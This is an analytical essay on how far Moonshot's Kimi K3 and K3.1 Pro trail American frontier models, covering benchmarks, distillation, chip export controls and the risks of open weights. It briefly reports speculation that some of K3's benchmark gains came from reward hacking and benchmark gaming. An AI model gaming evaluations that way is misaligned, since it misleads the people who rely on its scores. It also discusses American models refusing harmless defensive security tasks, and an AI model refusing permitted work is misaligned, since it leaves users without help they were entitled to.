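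Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind. He based this on how well K3 does math without writing out its reasoning, a test that excludes much of what post-training adds. K3 scored about halfway between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out roughly eight months before K3, but the midpoint between the two Opus releases was about eleven months before K3, so Greenblatt's evidence could support a longer lag.

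Mowshowitz based his lower bound for the gap on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 100 days before K3, and K3 still seemed solidly behind it, which implies a gap of at least about three months. He added the fourth month based on his own judgment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability shortly before K3 appeared. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

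Mowshowitz thought those figures understated the gap. They came from 70 tests of narrow skills, which Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 465*, and Mowshowitz thought open models did best on narrow tasks. AISI also tested the models on simulated network attacks with many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model for hacking even when it was new. Mowshowitz gave these results more weight because serious cyberattacks and automated AI research both consist of long tasks.

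Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V4-Pro 2.2 months behind closed models, based on when a closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI had estimated about eight months. Training on public tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

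Mowshowitz also cautioned that a shorter time gap needn't mean a smaller lead, because "the months are denser now." Epoch AI's findings give this some support. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, and eight points behind on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI about eight months, or about twice the average lag.

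### Benchmaxxing without training on the test

Mowshowitz thinks crude benchmaxxing, training on the test questions or something very close to them, works less well than it used to because there are more benchmarks and together they measure real abilities. But a lab can still make its model look better than it is. Benchmarks favor shallow tasks over deep ones and leave out much of what matters in practice, so a lab can concentrate on what they cover. It can also choose which strengths to display and run every test at maximum effort, which lets the model think for a very long time. Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort and published no cybersecurity scores.

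The complaint about effort is only partly right, because Moonshot also listed Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 at their maximum settings, so K3 had no special advantage over them. Cost is the better objection, since K3 came third on Lech Mazur's word-puzzle benchmark but cost more to run than Fable.

Moonshot's own results are also less flattering than its ranking suggests:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
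|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% | 20.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 55.7% |

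Scores on the top two tests are close to the maximum and hardly differ between models. On the bottom three, K3 trails the best American model by eight to ten points.

K3 beat all three American models on SWE-Marathon, which is some evidence against the idea that it is mainly good at shallow tasks. Its lead over Fable may not be real, because a weaker Claude model takes over when Fable refuses a request for safety reasons, and Moonshot disclosed that this happened on 35% of the tasks. Those refusals don't explain K3's lead over Sol or Opus 4.8, but Moonshot ran these tests itself, on an adapted version of the benchmark.

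Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, guessed at where K3's "outsized benchmark gains" came from:

| Source of the gains | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Benchmaxxing | 25% |
| Usemaxxing and shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking (scoring without doing the task properly) | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models didn't already have | 10% |

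Leech showed no calculation, and nobody outside Moonshot could check the numbers. The numbers also apply only to the gains that seemed surprisingly large, not to K3's ability as a whole. Mowshowitz presumed that benchmaxxing, usemaxxing and distillation all played a large part, but found cheating hard to assess. He also thought K3's size explained many of its gains. Leech's list doesn't include size, though Leech may have already allowed for it. And if K3 was exactly on the Chinese trend line, its gains may not have been outsized.

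### Distillation from Claude

One user found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. As with K2.5, this proves little by itself. Another user noticed that K3's reasoning followed the same pattern as Claude's, even ending with decisions about formatting.

Jan Betley, an AI researcher, found that both Claude and K3 give a lower probability that the AI bubble will pop when the question is about investing in Anthropic. It's hard to see how a model would pick up that quirk from stray chat transcripts on the web.

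K3's apparent weakness at hacking may be another sign that it was trained on Fable's answers. One security researcher found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, which is strange for a model so good at coding. Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples of how to do them. The researcher, however, suspected K3 was just bad at complex reasoning.

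Mowshowitz concluded that distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the whole explanation, and that Moonshot had probably distilled mostly from Fable. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to believe because Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3. Five weeks might be long enough to influence the last stage of post-training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work before then, and any earlier distillation would have had to use older models.

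### The case that K3 had caught up

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the release. The article relied on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. K3 beat Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. It also finished above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, while costing 40% less. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. Google's stock fell 4.4% and Nvidia's more than 2% on the day of the release, a much milder reaction than the one to R1.

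Mowshowitz rightly objected that Axios had declared the lead gone based on one benchmark. Voters comparing front-end code favor attractive pages, which K3 is unusually good at making, and people rarely give a chatbot a problem hard enough to distinguish the top models. K3's text ranking is still an achievement, because K3 placed ahead of a model that had been Anthropic's best a few weeks earlier.

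Some better-informed people were also impressed. roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that K3 was "at least on par with the modern public frontier models." He also expected people to find it somewhat less useful than its scores suggested. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with this second point but thought it was too early to claim parity. He also pointed out that roon's comparison covered only public models. Labs have stronger models they haven't released.

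Eleanor Berger, who replied to Mowshowitz, called K3 the first Chinese or open model that "feels like it belongs where the benchmarks place it," in the top three with Sol and Fable. Mowshowitz noted that almost everyone else disagreed. One developer said K3 got 70% to 90% of the way to what he wanted, and another gave it tasks that Fable had already done and found serious deficiencies. But few people had managed to use K3 much, because its servers were so overloaded that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers. The replies, including Berger's, are therefore weak evidence of how good K3 is.

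Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House before joining OpenAI, didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance, which is close to Mowshowitz's view. Ball judged K3 about equal to the best public models of early 2026 at agentic coding, which implies a gap of three and a half to six and a half months. So someone can think K3 is very good and still accept most of Mowshowitz's range for the gap.

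### What later tests found

AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the top American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The top American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. K3 did better on a simulated corporate network. TechInformed reported that, after testers gave it a foothold, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

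These results support Mowshowitz's view that K3 was nowhere near Mythos, and suggest that K3's coding scores were a poor guide to its hacking ability. They don't establish the size of the overall gap. CAISI warned that its estimate for K3 was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark about writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

In December, Raschka (2026) made a broader check in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a public closed model had an equal or better score. K3 was 95 days behind. Counted from K3's launch instead, the gap was 84 days.

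That is well short of Mowshowitz's minimum of four months, and about half his median. Part of the difference arises because Raschka's method leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't opened to the public. If Mythos would have outscored K3, as Mowshowitz assumed, the gap on the day the weights came out was at least 111 days, or close to four months. The method also uses benchmark scores without adjustment, and Mowshowitz expected K3 to do worse in practice than its scores implied.

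Raschka and Mowshowitz agree much more closely on the trend than on the size of the gap. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, so by his estimate the gap shrank by 27% between R1 and K3. Mowshowitz's estimate fell from eight months to six, or by 25%.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and its weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its main index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot cut the price by a third, to $2 and $10.

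Mowshowitz attributed much of K3's success to its size, and thought it would be a while before Moonshot could make another such increase. Instead, Moonshot made the model much better at the same size in three months. He was probably right that K3 was further behind in pretraining. But K3.1 Pro used the same pretraining, by then three months older, and still scored closer to the frontier on benchmarks, so a lag in pretraining evidently doesn't stop a lab from catching up on them.

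The gap may matter more in ordinary use. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and his co-host asked why the model got a mixed reaction despite its "incredible benchmarks." Mowshowitz had predicted something similar about K3. Online reactions may also be getting less reliable. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, covered the launch amid allegations about paid influencers.

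This time Moonshot did address hacking, by removing cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had scored 33%. The removal cut K3.1 Pro's odds of success by more than half but left them almost nine times as high as K3's. K3.1 Pro scored this much higher with the same base model, so K3's weakness is unlikely to have come from poor reasoning that only a better base model could fix.

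K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 by Raschka's measure, which put it 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

The American lead in points grew much faster than that. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the main Artificial Analysis index. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models.

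Raschka's figures also allow a rough test of whether a month of lag now represents more progress than it used to. On his index, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. So the closed frontier took 84 days to rise the 14 points from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's, then rose another 31 points in the next 93 days, to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. Progress comes in jumps when labs release models, so the exact rates mean little, but a three-month lag in December represented about twice as many points as a similar period over the summer.

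## Export controls, the race argument and the danger of open weights

Whenever a strong Chinese model comes out, Mowshowitz expects people in Washington to argue that export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, have failed because China has caught up. They would then call for the US to sell China the chips, drop the precautions that slow its own labs, and race. In his review of K3, he called it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the computing power to run them and build even better ones.

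Few people make the whole argument. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for selling the chips. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, also favors exports, but after K3 he argued mainly against regulation.

### Selling chips to China

Huang said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026 that China already had plenty of chips, and enough cheap energy to make up for their lower quality by using more of them. He argued that refusing to sell to China only pushes its developers toward Huawei, until models around the world run best on Chinese hardware. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Nvidia has also claimed that controls on its H20 chip didn't stop China's progress and only held back American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware.

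Mowshowitz replied point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and found the claims contradictory. Huang said that China had data centers sitting empty with the power already connected, which is hard to explain if it has all the chips it needs. He also said that the US had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. Patel put the American advantage over China at about ten times. On either figure, extra chips would matter a great deal to China. (Mowshowitz disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock, so he wasn't arguing for his own profit.)

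By then the US had loosened the rules. On December 8, 2025, it approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*). ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, supported the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that they would take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for research on the next generation of American chips, and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on US technology.

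Mowshowitz attacked the decision in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, and he didn't expect China to make anything better before the end of 2027. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so each H200 that goes to China is one that an American company doesn't get.

The harm from the sales depends on how many chips China gets. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, quotes an estimate that unrestricted sales would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 6.7 times, still a comfortable lead, and 1.2 times, which is close to parity. The government approves licenses case by case, according to CSIS, so it can still limit how many are sold.

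Mowshowitz has the better argument on dependence. China treats making its own chips as a matter of national security and will support Huawei whatever Nvidia sells. If Nvidia's sales threatened Huawei, Beijing would block them. In August 2025, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s again, Mowshowitz noted that China had decided it didn't want them. Beijing may turn down H200s too, and he accepts that allowing the sales would then do little harm.

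He wrote that there was essentially no good case for the sales beyond the general benefits of trade. One of his readers argued in the comments that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, especially if China benefits from the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. He doesn't consider this argument in his post, and it's more serious than Huang's.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

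Mowshowitz's main reason for keeping the export controls is that Chinese labs are short of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly said so. He takes its V3.2 paper to show that the model could have been far more capable, and faster to use, with more computing power.

Chinese chips haven't made up the shortage. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, journalists whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that after R1 the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's planned successor, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. One of the journalists' sources said this was the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May 2025. Manufacturing is a problem too. Asia Society estimates that China's best chipmaking process costs 40 to 50 percent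 more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and that the share of its chips that work is only about a third as large.

The R2 story is good evidence against Huang's claim that Huawei can replace whatever Nvidia doesn't sell. But it also gives Huang some support against Mowshowitz, who says the choice of chip matters little because labs can move a model from one kind to another with modest losses. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. DeepSeek couldn't make that move for training, even with its government pushing for it. Huawei's chips may have been too poor, but developers may also be more tied to Nvidia's software than Mowshowitz allows.

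After K2.5 came out, Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and export controls, pointed out that Moonshot had trained on Nvidia chips and called claims that the controls had failed "misguided." Mowshowitz quoted him under the heading "Export Controls Are Working," but added that the controls worked less well than one would hope, which he blamed on enforcement.

Heim's point shows that Moonshot still needed American chips and got them. Enforcement may be only part of the problem. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim explained that Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules by designing the H20 to fall just below their limits. A lab that bought H20s while they were legal didn't evade the controls.

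### Whether a smaller gap counts against the controls

By Mowshowitz's estimates, the gap shrank between R1 and K3, while the controls were in force throughout. This suggests that a shortage of chips holds back a follower less than one might expect. It doesn't show that the controls failed, since nobody knows how small the gap would be without them.

Distillation could explain part of the narrowing. It lets a lab benefit from computing power that an American company paid for, and limits on chip sales don't stop it. Smuggling could also explain part of it. Shortly before Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a scheme to get H100s and H200s into China. In November 2026 a House committee accused China of using sophisticated smuggling networks, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).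 Neither the plea nor the accusation establishes how many smuggled chips DeepSeek or Moonshot has.

Explanations like these can excuse any result, because a widening gap can be credited to the controls and a narrowing one blamed on cheating. To his credit, Mowshowitz wrote in June 2025 what he would learn from R2, including how big a barrier the chip shortage was. He said an impressive R2 within a few months would be a huge deal, and a disappointing one would be strong evidence that the panic over R1 had been an overreaction. DeepSeek's next big model was V4, which didn't arrive until April 2026 and was well behind the frontier. This supported his position. K3 was less favorable to it, but he kept his view of the controls.

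Mowshowitz's case against selling chips to China doesn't depend on how far behind Chinese labs are, so his position is less stubborn than it looks. More chips would help those labs whether they are two months behind or twelve. If they had caught up, the US would have more reason to keep its advantage in chips. His case would be weaker if a Chinese lab were training frontier models on Huawei's chips, with computing power to spare. Moonshot's overloaded servers at the launch of K3 suggest that China isn't close to that.

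### Racing and precautions

The day after K3's release, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, in a post quoted by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He said other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down."

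Mowshowitz answers this kind of argument by saying that computing power matters more to the race than anything else, so nobody who wants to sell China H200s is putting the race first. His answer shows that his opponents are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that slowing down is safe.

His better reply is that China is following. He thinks becoming the leader would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if America paused completely. That is plausible for labs that rely on distillation. But a pause would also give Chinese labs time to build up their own research, and he doesn't say how long "a while" is.

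Sacks also promoted reports that K3 had done a defensive security task that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, and concluded that American models should not refuse anything K3 can do. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should refuse fewer harmless requests, but a filter strict enough to catch every dangerous request will always block some harmless ones. He says models would ideally refuse only what people couldn't get done elsewhere, but that is hard to build. Sacks still has a point about the easier tasks, because once a free model will do them, refusals mostly inconvenience honest users.

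### Why China gives its models away

Mowshowitz says he has no inside information about Beijing's thinking. He guesses that Chinese leaders know they are behind in models and computing power, and have chosen to let American labs go first and then copy them efficiently. Publishing the weights spreads Chinese models around the world and earns prestige. He thinks the leaders recognize that frontier AI raises serious security concerns but don't yet grasp how powerful it may soon become. He expects them to keep supporting openness until it looks dangerous, then clamp down hard, as they did over Covid. He considers this a reasonable strategy for their position.

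Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was surprised that China still allowed such releases. He attributed about 75% of China's tolerance to "strategic blindness" and the rest to its usual policy of aggressive exporting and a shortage of chips for serving customers. That shortage would make open weights partly an unintended result of US export controls, since a company that can't serve many customers loses less by giving its model away.

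If Ball is right, the controls have a drawback that Mowshowitz doesn't account for. He supports them because he fears what Chinese labs could build with more chips, but they may also encourage those labs to publish their weights, which he thinks is the most dangerous way to release a strong model. The effect is probably small. Ball gave the controls only part of a quarter of the blame, and he also thought the companies published weights because few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model, which more chips wouldn't necessarily change.

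### The danger of open weights

A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without that supervision and remove its built-in safeguards, which CFR describes as relatively easy. Mowshowitz's standing heading for the subject is "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This."

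"Nothing" is a little strong, because Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data left gaps in the model's knowledge that a user can't simply remove. But someone with the weights can train the missing skills back in.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies argued for open models in a letter on July 24, 2026. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. According to Fortune (2026), the letter also claims that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity." In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz replied that the safety argument works for software because many people can read the code and find its flaws, which mostly isn't true of weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter, but said in a statement published by Anthropic that he thought it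 at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders.

A stronger argument for open models, unrelated to safety, is that only they can truly belong to the user, as Astral Codex Ten points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. People who use closed models depend on what a few companies permit. Mowshowitz thinks openness would eventually take away more freedom than it gave, because governments would respond to a disaster with far more surveillance. That would happen only if there were a disaster, whereas people already depend on a few companies.

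Ball added that open models slow progress at the frontier by making it less profitable to invest in. Mowshowitz accepts that this effect is real, but also thinks that open releases help other labs catch up.

For K3, he gave about a 10% chance that "we regret letting this happen" and about a 2% chance that the release was a rather serious mistake. He thought the most likely outcome was a modest increase in ordinary trouble. These are guesses, and he didn't define regret, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right. They are also less reassuring than they sound, because K3 was one release among many. If ten releases each carried the same independent risks, there would be a 65% chance of regretting at least one and an 18% chance that at least one was a serious mistake.

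### GLM-5.3 and the Mythos threshold

Mowshowitz was much more worried about an open model as capable as Mythos. He worried about its ability to combine hacking skills and carry out attacks by itself, at scale, and didn't think any single skill set it apart. In his K3 review, he expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless Beijing stepped in. Less than two weeks later, in *AI #179 Part 2*, he wrote more vaguely that this would probably happen "within a year."

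In August, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Fable 5 or Sol. On a test of writing exploits, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu at first gave the model only to selected security partners, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so many more people can run it.

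Zhipu's own tests don't show whether GLM-5.3 reached the threshold. In September, however, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Judged only on building exploits, Mowshowitz's forecast came true more than three months early. But he meant more than that, and the finding doesn't show that the model can run whole attacks at scale.

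The committee concluded that nobody can still assume China is safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its own evidence puts the model about five months after Mythos Preview, only slightly less than six. But five months may be too short to fix the flaws such a model can find.

Beijing didn't stop the release of GLM-5.3. Either its leaders didn't think the model was dangerous enough, or Mowshowitz overestimated how ready they were to act. The House report mentions that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would fit his expectation, but restricting later models wouldn't undo the release of GLM-5.3.

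Attackers don't need a model that strong. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### A ban or narrower limits

The US government had considered acting against Chinese models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked both ideas, but K3 revived talk of a ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

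Mowshowitz was "absolutely not in favor" of a ban. He called the hosting rule deeply stupid because it would drive business to competitors and accomplish nothing. He would, however, at least consider treating Chinese models as a supply-chain risk and keeping them out of critical infrastructure. Ball, who also opposed a ban, predicted that the government would instead issue enough official warnings to scare off banks and other regulated companies, while leaving startups alone.

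Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition." Mowshowitz denied that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the proposal, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. But an anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies came forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. That account makes Mowshowitz's denial less certain, but one unnamed source isn't enough to show that Sacks was right about K3.

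The government's next steps were closer to Ball's prediction than to a ban. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property, and could sanction them for it. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

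On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The chairs compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), which is close to the limits Mowshowitz had said he would consider.

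The evidence of dependence is mixed. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its assistant, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months. But that model was part of a larger system, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb also runs its copies on servers in the US, where Alibaba can't access them. Hidden flaws are a better reason to keep the models out of a power grid than the difficulty of replacing them.

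Limits on American companies also don't stop attackers, who can download the same weights anywhere. Amodei made this objection to a ban in July. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to work, which he thinks may be possible because China also has reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons.
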